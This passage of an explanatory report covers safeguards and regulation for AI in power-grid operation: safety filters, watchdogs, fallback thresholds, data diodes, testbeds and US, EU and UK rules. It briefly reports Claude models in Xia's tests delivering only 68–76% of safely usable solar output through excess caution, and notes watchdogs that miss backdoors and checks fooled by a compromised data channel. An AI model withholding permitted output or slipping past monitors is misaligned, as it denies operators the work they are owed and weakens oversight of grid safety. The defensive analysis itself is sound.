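A physics-constrained model is built so that its answers obey some of the grid's physical laws. In the two-plant example, the model could choose only the western plant's output and subtract it from demand to get the city plant's: 1,500 − 1,000 = 500 MW. Supply would then always equal demand, though a line could still be overloaded. *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) combines this kind of calculation with a series of corrections that bring the answer within the other limits. On a 57-node test network, its answers met the limits and cost about 0.2% more than the best solution, and it ran about ten times as fast as a conventional solver.

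Some methods only penalize a model for breaking limits during training, which makes violations rarer but still possible. Stewart and colleagues note that building physical constraints into a model takes more computing power. Checking the model's answer afterwards is easier to add to an existing product, but if the answer fails the check, the calculation has to start again.

Engineers can put a safety filter between a program trained by reinforcement learning and the equipment it controls. The filter in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates each proposed action a short time ahead and rejects it if it would overload lines or split the grid. The paper trains programs on a small grid and tests them on a 118-node grid without retraining. This is a sensible test because the filter's protection should depend on an accurate simulator,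 not on what the program has learned.

A filter also needs a safe response for when it rejects an action. Rafy's software does nothing and alerts a person. That is fine if the grid is within its limits, but if a line is already overloaded, doing nothing lets it overheat. A filter can also make a bad program look good by blocking its mistakes, so staff should record how often the filter rejects an action. A rising number of rejections is an early sign that the program no longer suits the grid.

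Limits on the size and speed of changes don't need a grid model, so they still work when the network records are wrong. They would catch a misplaced decimal point that turned 100 MW into 1,000 MW. But they miss errors that build up in small steps. A program that moves 50 MW the wrong way every five minutes has moved 600 MW after an hour, so there should also be a limit on the total. Strict limits are a hindrance in an emergency, when a controller may need to replace 2 GW within seconds.

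### Backups, watchdogs and fallback

A second model helps only if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose two forecasting models each fail badly on 2% of days. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on the same day about once in seven years. If a quarter of each model's failures come from errors in a weather forecast that both use, they fail together almost twice a year. ERCOT's backups had a similar weakness during Winter Storm Elliott.

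Systems from different suppliers can still fail together. Xia cites experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Asking the same source twice doesn't help either. When Xia's check requested new readings over the compromised channel, it still approved 94% of unsafe requests. A conventional method that uses different data is often a better backup than another neural network, even if it is less accurate on normal days.

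A watchdog is a separate program that monitors the AI system's health. Stewart and colleagues report that some utilities have watchdogs that track processing time and the quality of the input data, but they don't name the utilities or report results. Such a watchdog can detect a stalled model or an old reading, but not a wrong answer that arrives on time. Engineers can improve it by having it regularly test the model on a saved case with a known answer, which would reveal a damaged or accidentally replaced model, but not a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test. Each watchdog also produces some false alarms and needs maintenance.

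CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with eight other government agencies, recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning to a non-AI system. With a single threshold, such as a forecast error of 4%, control could pass back and forth every few minutes if the error varies around that level. A utility could instead switch away from the AI at 4% and return to it only after the error has stayed below 2% for several hours. The non-AI system also has to keep track of current plant outputs, or they may jump suddenly when it takes over.

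Google has used such safeguards in an AI system that controls data centre cooling, which Gamble and Gao describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence. The local control system checks the remaining instructions against its own limits, and staff can return to conventional control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, even though it had deliberately restricted the AI to a narrower range than it could have allowed. This is the company's own account, and a cooling system usually gives staff more time to react than a grid does.

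### Keeping the AI outside the control network

A one-way data link lets measurements leave the OT network but lets nothing back in. The strictest version, a data diode, has a light source on one side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other, so no software error can reverse the flow. Nuclear plants have long used such devices. CISA recommends one-way transfers where data must cross into business networks. More generally, it recommends systems that push data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to OT.

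An intruder who takes over a forecasting server outside the link can't use that link to open a breaker. But the forecast still has to reach the control room. If a person copies it into the dispatch software, a false forecast gets in as easily as a true one. A second link for forecasts is faster, but it should accept only numbers in a fixed format and range. Separation also prevents direct control by the AI and slows updates. It works only if there is no forgotten connection elsewhere, such as the private mobile network that attackers used in Poland.

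### Running the grid without the AI

Stewart and colleagues want every AI system to have at least a manual override. An override is useful only if enough trained people are available to take over the work. CAISO's outage reviews, for example, used to fill about five full shifts a day. If a grid operator kept only one reviewer after automating such work, it would have to postpone most planned maintenance whenever the AI failed.

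Drills can reveal this kind of shortage before an emergency. A control room could run one shift a month without its AI tools and record which tasks fall behind. That shift would be less efficient, but staff would get practice and managers would find out whether the old procedures still work. CISA recommends that operators add steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system to their existing emergency plans.

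Manual operation has worked on real grids, though these examples involve cyberattacks rather than AI failures. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand after the 2015 cyberattack on the country's grid. In 2018, the US defence research agency DARPA had engineers restart an isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of hackers attacked it.

### Testing before use

Replaying past events is the cheapest test. Engineers give the model the data that were available before a storm or blackout and compare its advice with what happened. They must keep the event out of the training data, or the model may already have learned what happened. Replay can't fully show what would have happened if people had acted on different advice, because the records only show how the grid responded to what they actually did.

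A digital twin can calculate that response. Engineers can disconnect lines and falsify readings there to see what the model recommends, without risk to customers. Stewart and colleagues call digital twins an emerging best practice but warn that errors in simulated data can add up to around 10%. A twin built from the utility's own records will also repeat any mistakes in them. CISA recommends starting with simple, fast tests and later connecting real equipment to the simulation, which can expose delays and incompatible devices.

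In shadow operation, the AI receives live data and makes recommendations, but staff continue to run the grid with the existing system. This shows how the AI copes with missing readings and ordinary changes, but it may take years to show how it copes with rare events. If a severe storm comes once in five years on average, a six-month trial has about a one in ten chance of including one.

Stewart and colleagues suggest that a utility could allow more automation once, for example, 99% of a model's recommendations have proved correct. At that rate, a model that makes one recommendation every five minutes would still make about three wrong ones a day. Stewart and colleagues also suggest relaxing the independent checks as trust grows, which is risky because the checks are most needed in rare cases that a trial may not have included.

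Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for failures. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) uses a second program to alter the generation, demand and line-flow readings that an AI controller receives from a simulated 14-node grid. The researchers measure how much the controller's performance changes and map where false readings do the most harm. A utility could use such a map to decide which meters to protect first. The test covers only the false readings that the second program can produce.

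#### Mjölnir and other test facilities

Few utilities have the staff to build such tests themselves. In April 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and DOE's cybersecurity office launched Mjölnir, a shared testbed for AI models used in grid operation and planning. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model and run a range of attacks on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal confidential data, and how well it works when something else has failed. A utility can compare two vendors' products by running the same attacks on both.

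The laboratory has since added Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In one, testers change a single part of the system, such as its instructions or tools, and measure the effect. In the other, they make a task steadily harder until the model fails.

Neither announcement includes test results, so readers can't yet judge how well the testbeds predict failures on a working grid. Publishing detailed results could help attackers, but even summary figures would show whether the products on sale differ much.

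Idaho National Laboratory has its own real grid, where it can test equipment at up to 138,000 volts. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, describes the laboratory's voluntary programme for testing grid AI. At the programme's first workshop, many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of the products they wanted to sell. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) is a partner in another project to develop AI tools that defend solar installations and other small power sources against attacks, along with a testbed that includes real hardware.

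### More safeguards where failure would do more harm

Idaho's Stewart and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards where failure would have worse consequences. A program that writes outage texts to customers may need little more than a record of its messages and an off switch. For a maintenance model, staff should review its advice and inspect some of the equipment it rates as healthy. A program that gives dispatch advice warrants the whole chain of safeguards in the two-plant example. A program that switches high-voltage equipment by itself should also have limits enforced by a separate device, because it might act before anyone could intervene.

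The rule keeps a small utility from spending its limited budget on low-risk tools. But the utility has to rate the consequences correctly, and these can change even if the model doesn't, for example if staff stop checking a forecast by hand.

Stewart and colleagues apply the same rule to where a model runs. They consider the public cloud suitable for low-consequence uses, the utility's own servers for more serious ones, and field devices for some of the most serious. A model on a field device in a substation can respond quickly and keeps working if communications fail. But field devices have limited computing power, and the models on them are among the hardest to supervise.

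### How strong is the evidence?

Some of these safeguards have a long record in conventional systems but little or none with grid AI:

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Power-flow and contingency checks | Daily use with conventional dispatch, simulation with AI |
| Independent meters and trial steps | Simulation |
| Physics-constrained models and safety filters | Simulation |
| Output limits with fallback | Field use in Google's data centres, recommendations for grids |
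| Backup forecasts | Field use at ERCOT during a storm |
| Watchdogs | Reported use at unnamed utilities, no results |
| One-way links | Field use in nuclear plants, recommendations for AI |
| Manual operation | Field use after an attack in Ukraine, without AI |
| Shadow operation | Recommendations |

Utilities may have tested more than this without publishing the results. A safeguard's record in other systems is also better evidence of how it will handle some failures than others. A data diode blocks incoming traffic whether or not the computer outside runs AI, but a person who is good at checking a conventional program may be worse at checking one trained on data.

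### Do the checks cancel out the speed?

Checking an answer usually takes much less work than finding one, so utilities can check an AI's output and still keep most of the speed that is largely why they want it. Suppose conventional software needs 60 seconds to find the cheapest safe dispatch. If a neural network produces an answer in 1 second and a full check takes 5, the total is 6 seconds, a tenth of the time. A long series of checks, however, could cancel this advantage.

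This advantage shrinks when answers fail the check. If 10% fail and the conventional software has to start over, the average time is 6 + 0.1 × 60 = 12 seconds. In a storm, 60% might fail, and the average would be 42 seconds. When an answer fails, the whole process takes 66 seconds, compared with 60 without AI. The utility can avoid this delay by running both methods at once, but then it has to run the full conventional calculation every time.

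Even a fast check can reduce efficiency by rejecting safe actions near a limit, which wastes cheap power. But an overly cautious tool can waste more. In Xia's tests, Claude models without a compulsory check delivered 68–76% of the extra solar output that was safe, while a simple program that used its data without questioning it delivered 96% with the check in place. A reliable check may therefore let a utility use a less cautious tool.

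Human approval is fast enough for planning and much of five-minute dispatch, but not for a controller that must act within a second. For such a controller, engineers can approve a range of actions in advance and have a separate device enforce that range. If that device would be too slow, a relay with a fixed setting is probably better.

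## What do regulators and standards require?

Utilities can adopt all of these safeguards voluntarily, but for most uses of AI on the grid, no law requires them to. North American utilities must follow strict rules for keeping the bulk power system reliable and secure, but regulators wrote those rules with conventional software in mind. Most AI-specific guidance is optional. The European Union (EU) has a binding AI law that covers some electricity systems, but the relevant duties don't start until December 2027.

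### Who makes the rules in the United States

State and federal regulators share authority over American utilities. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) explains that state commissions set retail rates and review utilities' plans for new power plants, while FERC oversees wholesale power sales and wholesale transmission service. FERC also approves the reliability standards that NERC writes, which then become mandatory. A violation can cost a utility more than $1 million a day.

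Federal reliability law does not cover local distribution, which is mainly left to the states. Many municipal and cooperative utilities answer to a city council or their own board instead of a state commission. As a result, the utilities with the least bargaining power over vendors often also have the least outside supervision.

### What NERC's security standards cover

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards apply to computers whose failure or misuse would harm the bulk power system within 15 minutes. Utilities have to ignore backups when they apply this test, so adding a backup server doesn't exempt the original.

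Utilities then sort the systems that meet the test by their possible impact. The main control centres of large grid operators are high impact. The controls of a power station with 1,500 MW or more at one site are usually medium impact. Most of the rest are low impact and subject to much lighter requirements.

For high- and medium-impact systems, a utility must run background checks on people who have access and remove that access within 24 hours of someone leaving. Remote users must connect through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in more than one way.

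The standard on change control, CIP-010, requires a record of each system's operating system, installed programs, open network ports and security patches. Staff must authorise any change to these, work out beforehand which security controls it could affect, and verify afterwards that the controls still work. If the supplier offers a way to do so, they must also verify where new software came from and that nobody has altered it.

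The supplier standard, CIP-013, requires utilities to have a written purchasing plan that covers how suppliers will report break-ins and known flaws, how the utility will verify their software, and how it will control their remote access. These duties fall on the utility, so NERC can't fine a vendor that refuses to cooperate. Utilities also don't have to renegotiate existing contracts. In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen the supplier rules, though the order was about suppliers in general, not AI.

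### Where AI fits badly

The 15-minute test leaves out AI systems whose mistakes take effect slowly. A day-ahead forecast that is 2 GW too low may cause a shortage the next evening, but it has no effect in the first 15 minutes. The same model could fall under the standards if it also supplied forecasts for five-minute dispatch. A utility that connects the forecasting server to the protected control network also takes on many of the CIP duties for that server, which is another reason to keep the server off that network.

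Retraining is a problem for change control. CIP-010 doesn't make clear whether a retrained model's new parameters count as a software change. If they do, each utility using a model that retrains weekly needs 52 reviews a year. If they don't, the model's behaviour can change every week without any record. Even a full review would concern security controls such as passwords and open ports, so a model that had become much worse at forecasting demand in a deep freeze could still pass.

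The CIP standards are hard to apply to cloud services because they were written for utilities that know which machines they are using and who has access to them. A cloud company may move a program among thousands of servers, and its staff work for many customers. Since 2024, revised standards have made it easier for utilities to store confidential grid information in the cloud, as long as they control who can read it. Running a high-impact control system in the cloud is much harder, because the utility would have to prove that the cloud company's buildings and staff meet the requirements.

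The standards don't cover most distribution equipment, with exceptions such as automatic load-shedding systems that can disconnect 300 MW or more. They usually don't cover smart meters with remote switches, even though opening enough of those switches at once could cut off more than 300 MW.

The CIP standards also set no minimum accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for Texas RE, NERC's regional partner in Texas, includes a model that labels points on a small distribution network as normal or at risk of voltage problems. The model was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 risky points. It was a teaching example, and a distribution network would usually be exempt from the standards. But a utility could use a model that misses a quarter of dangerous cases in a high-impact control centre and still meet every CIP requirement.

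Other NERC standards partly fill this gap by regulating how utilities operate the grid. Transmission operators must assess the state of their network at least every 30 minutes and have a procedure for judging whether the analysis is good enough. They must also have a monitor that warns control-room operators when alarm software fails, which FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003. These duties apply whether or not the software uses AI, but they don't require a utility to test a learned model on rare events or keep old versions of the model.

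### What NERC and FERC did about AI in 2026

No mandatory NERC standard appears to cover machine learning specifically. The best-known federal actions on AI and the grid in 2026 concerned AI's demand for electricity, not how control rooms should use AI models. Utility Dive reports that FERC issued an order on 18 June about transmission for large flexible customers, such as data centres, and that NERC published guidelines on reducing the risks from large customers.

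Texas RE rates AI as a "moderate" risk to reliability, partly because of data centres' electricity demand and partly because of errors, misuse and security flaws. Dziho advises utilities to fit AI into the existing NERC and CIP rules, have people review its recommendations, and limit access by role. This advice is sensible but doesn't settle whether a retrained model counts as changed software.

### Four principles from nine agencies

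The most detailed government advice on AI in OT is the CISA guidance published on 3 December 2025, which recommends fallback thresholds and one-way data links. CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, wrote it with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Its four principles are to understand AI, decide whether OT needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

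The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it can generate false information. By safety they mean preventing physical harm to people, equipment or the environment. They say language models are typically used on office networks, perhaps with data exported from OT, while predictive models are more often used in the equipment itself and the systems that supervise it. They also want staff to learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or their own senses.

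The agencies advise utilities to ask, before buying AI, whether an established technology would do the job. Their example is a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead with few false alarms. Its targets include cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the example mentions is replacing equipment too early. It oddly omits the risk that the model misses a failing generator, which could do far more harm.

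Some of the most useful advice is about contracts. The agencies suggest that utilities ask vendors to:

- list the AI features in a product, its software components, and where its models run
- report signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as ordinary security flaws
- state whether they will train models on the utility's data, and where they will store that data
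- let the utility switch off AI features, and offer a version that works without a constant internet connection

The duty to report bad advice would be especially valuable. Vendors commonly announce security flaws, but a customer may never learn that a model gave another utility a dangerous recommendation.

The agencies recommend clear responsibilities, regular audits and a record of the AI's inputs and outputs. These records should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what gave an instruction. The agencies acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly suit office systems, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology (OT).

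The last principle makes people responsible for safety, even when AI helps. The agencies say utilities should limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, and AI-run processes should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also want operators to know how many false alarms to expect for each real one, which is more useful than a general accuracy figure when real events are rare.

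The document states that everything in it is voluntary. It may still influence contracts, insurance and lawsuits, because a utility that ignored it could have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care.

### The Department of Energy's role

DOE's April 2024 report, the source of the four risk categories, was a first assessment that DOE planned to update. DOE wrote it under an October 2023 executive order that also required agencies to assess AI risks to critical infrastructure at least once a year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and DOE doesn't appear to have published an update since.

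GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found problems with the first round of assessments and concluded that the Department of Homeland Security needed to improve its guidance to the agencies that assessed each sector.

DOE's newer work is mainly research and testing. Its programme for defensive AI tools, AI-FORTS (Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems), may give utilities better protection, but it doesn't require them to use the tools. It also doesn't replace a public assessment, which would compare the risks of different uses and show whether they had changed since 2024.

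### States begin by asking what is in use

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls this an audit and reports that it covers gas, water and electric utilities, but so far the commission has asked for information and has not reported any inspections.

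The commission acted because utilities were using AI for more of their daily work while "the actual extent and scope" of that use remained unclear, according to the order, as quoted by Utility Dive. The commission listed made-up answers, bias, poor transparency, privacy problems, configuration errors and cyberattacks as possible risks to safety and reliability. It also mentioned "functional brittleness", meaning that models work well until conditions change. It didn't cite a blackout or any other specific AI failure as the reason for acting.

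Each utility must file a complete inventory of its AI uses and its policies and procedures for them. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted frameworks for managing AI. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that the first filings were due within 60 days, or by about 16 November, with further reports twice a year. The commission will use these filings and reports to decide what new regulations it needs.

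The inventory may be very long because the order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals set by people. A simple formula that predicts demand from temperature could meet that definition, and so could the optimal power flow software that utilities have used for decades. An unranked list of 300 programs would be much less useful to the commission than one ranked by how much each program could affect the grid.

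New York is also working on binding cybersecurity rules. Hodgson Russ' *The New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps* describes draft regulations for utilities' IT systems, which the commission released for comment in June 2025.

Other states are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to review utilities' use of AI. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the two officials want details of each AI system, its human oversight and its outside vendors. Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026) reports that their petition cites statements about AI from the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource.

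The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) announces a more optimistic inquiry, opened in March, into using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably".

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest general duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. A model that detects overheating in a transformer and disconnects it before it catches fire would probably qualify, but a chatbot that answers questions about bills would not.

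The boundary is less clear for systems that run the grid. The Act's introductory notes describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A literal reading could include an alarm that monitors a voltage controller but exclude the controller, even though the controller could do more damage. The notes aren't binding, and the Act's definition is broader, so regulators could still treat the controller as high-risk. The notes also exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

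A vendor can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow or preparatory task. The vendor must document its reasons, and regulators can disagree.

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. It must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life and use suitable training data
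- keep technical documentation and make the system record events automatically
- design the system so that people can oversee it, and give them clear instructions
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- assess whether the system meets the rules before selling it, then monitor it in use

For electricity systems, the provider can normally do this assessment itself, without an outside inspector. It must also report serious incidents, and must do so within two days if the AI has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

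The utility that uses the system, called the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, make sure any input data it controls are suitable, and keep the automatic records for at least six months. If it notices a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. A utility that builds its own high-risk model also has the provider's duties.

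These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for electricity and other listed uses. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so some older systems could remain exempt for years.

#### Cybersecurity rules and British guidance

The EU also has a cybersecurity code for electricity. It has been in force since 2024, and EU authorities are introducing its requirements in stages. The code covers companies whose failure could disrupt power flows between countries. They must assess their risks, report serious attacks quickly, and apply minimum security controls, including controls on suppliers. The code applies whether or not a system uses AI, so it could require a utility to protect a forecasting server even if the AI Act doesn't treat the forecast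 as high-risk.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In May 2025 its energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI that covers safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability. The guidance creates no new duties, and energy companies that use AI remain responsible under their existing licences and the law.

### One forecaster under two sets of rules

Suppose a vendor runs a demand forecaster on its own cloud servers and retrains it every Monday. A utility sends the vendor meter readings and uses the forecasts to decide which plants to start the next day.

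Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is working with Google on a similar project, a custom forecasting model. The utility's chief financial officer said a one-degree error in the weather forecast can change demand by about 100 MW, according to Utility Dive. Buying emergency power to cover a shortage could cost up to $100,000 an hour. She said people would remain accountable for decisions. Utility Dive didn't report how often the model will be retrained.

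The table shows how the main rules would probably apply to the imaginary forecaster. The EU column describes the AI Act from December 2027.

| Question | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Do special duties apply to the day-ahead forecast? | Probably not, because an error takes more than 15 minutes to have an effect | Probably not, because the forecast doesn't directly protect people or equipment |
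| What if the model can disconnect customers by itself to prevent an overload? | The CIP standards apply if this could quickly harm the bulk power system | The model is probably high-risk |
| If special duties apply, what happens when the model retrains? | The utility may have to review each version as a software change | The vendor needs no new assessment for changes it planned and documented in advance |
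| Who has the duties? | The utility | The vendor and the utility |
| Must the model be accurate? | No standard sets a minimum, but the utility must keep supply and demand in balance | If high-risk, it must be suitably accurate, and the vendor must state how accurate it is |

Even if it has no special duties, the American utility has to protect any confidential grid information it sends to the vendor. In New York, it would also have to list the forecaster in its inventory. The European utility may have security duties under the electricity code.

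The EU's treatment of retraining is more practical than a full review every week because the vendor can specify acceptable changes in advance. For example, the plan could allow a new version of a forecaster to replace the old one only if its error on the 20 coldest days in the test data rises by no more than a tenth. If the old version was typically off by 4% on those days, the new one could be off by at most 4.4%. The vendor would have to keep those days out of the training data. A change beyond the plan, such as letting the forecaster switch equipment, would need a new assessment.

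Neither place would require the day-ahead forecaster's near misses to appear in a public record. If a forecast were 2 GW too low and reserve covered the difference, no customer would lose power, so the error would not normally trigger an incident report. Other utilities with the same product might learn about it only if the vendor told them.

### Who pays for a blackout?

American customers often can't recover their losses from a utility after an outage, because terms of service commonly limit the utility's liability to gross negligence or worse. New York's highest court narrowed liability further in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985). A tenant had fallen on dark stairs in his building during the 1977 New York City blackout, and another case had found Con Edison grossly negligent. The court still ruled that he couldn't sue the company over the fall, because his landlord was the customer for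 the stairway lighting.

A utility may try to recover its costs from an AI vendor, but software contracts often cap what the vendor must pay. Suppose a bad forecast forces a utility to buy emergency power at $100,000 an hour for 20 hours. If the contract caps damages at a yearly fee of $500,000, the utility bears $1.5 million of the $2 million loss. Its regulator then has to decide whether customers should pay that amount through their rates. The regulator can refuse if it finds that the utility used AI carelessly, which gives the utility a reason to test the product even if no AI rule requires it.

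In the EU, new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes it too difficult to prove. The rules cover injury and damage to private property but not a factory's lost production, so they would leave out much of the cost of a blackout.

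### Are AI-specific rules necessary?

Supporters of the present rules can argue that a grid operator must keep supply and demand in balance whatever software it uses. A model failure doesn't excuse breaking the standard, so the operator already has a reason to test its model and keep a fallback. Rules about results also last longer than rules about technology. A definition of AI can be too broad, as New York's may be, or so narrow that vendors design products to avoid it. A utility might also keep using a less accurate conventional forecast to avoid the paperwork.

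This argument is strongest where failures are quick and visible. If a controller wrongly disconnects a power plant, the operator can see the result and investigate. The argument is much weaker for rare events, since a model can meet every performance target for years before it fails in a record freeze. A fine afterwards doesn't help the people who lost heating, and a regulator may struggle to find the cause if the vendor has since replaced the model 50 times.

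Existing duties also apply to each utility separately, so they don't address the risk that one bad update lowers the forecasts of many neighbouring utilities at once. A regulator with an inventory covering all of them could see this risk, which no utility can see from its own records.

The rule about alarm monitors suggests a way to regulate AI without defining it. The rule requires protection against a known way of failing in a particular function, whatever software performs it. Regulators could similarly require utilities to keep each version of any program whose behaviour changes through retraining, and to test each version on extreme days before use. They could also require utilities to report serious forecasting errors that reserve happened to cover. Small utilities would need vendors to do much of this work, but the present NERC standards give them no power to insist on it.
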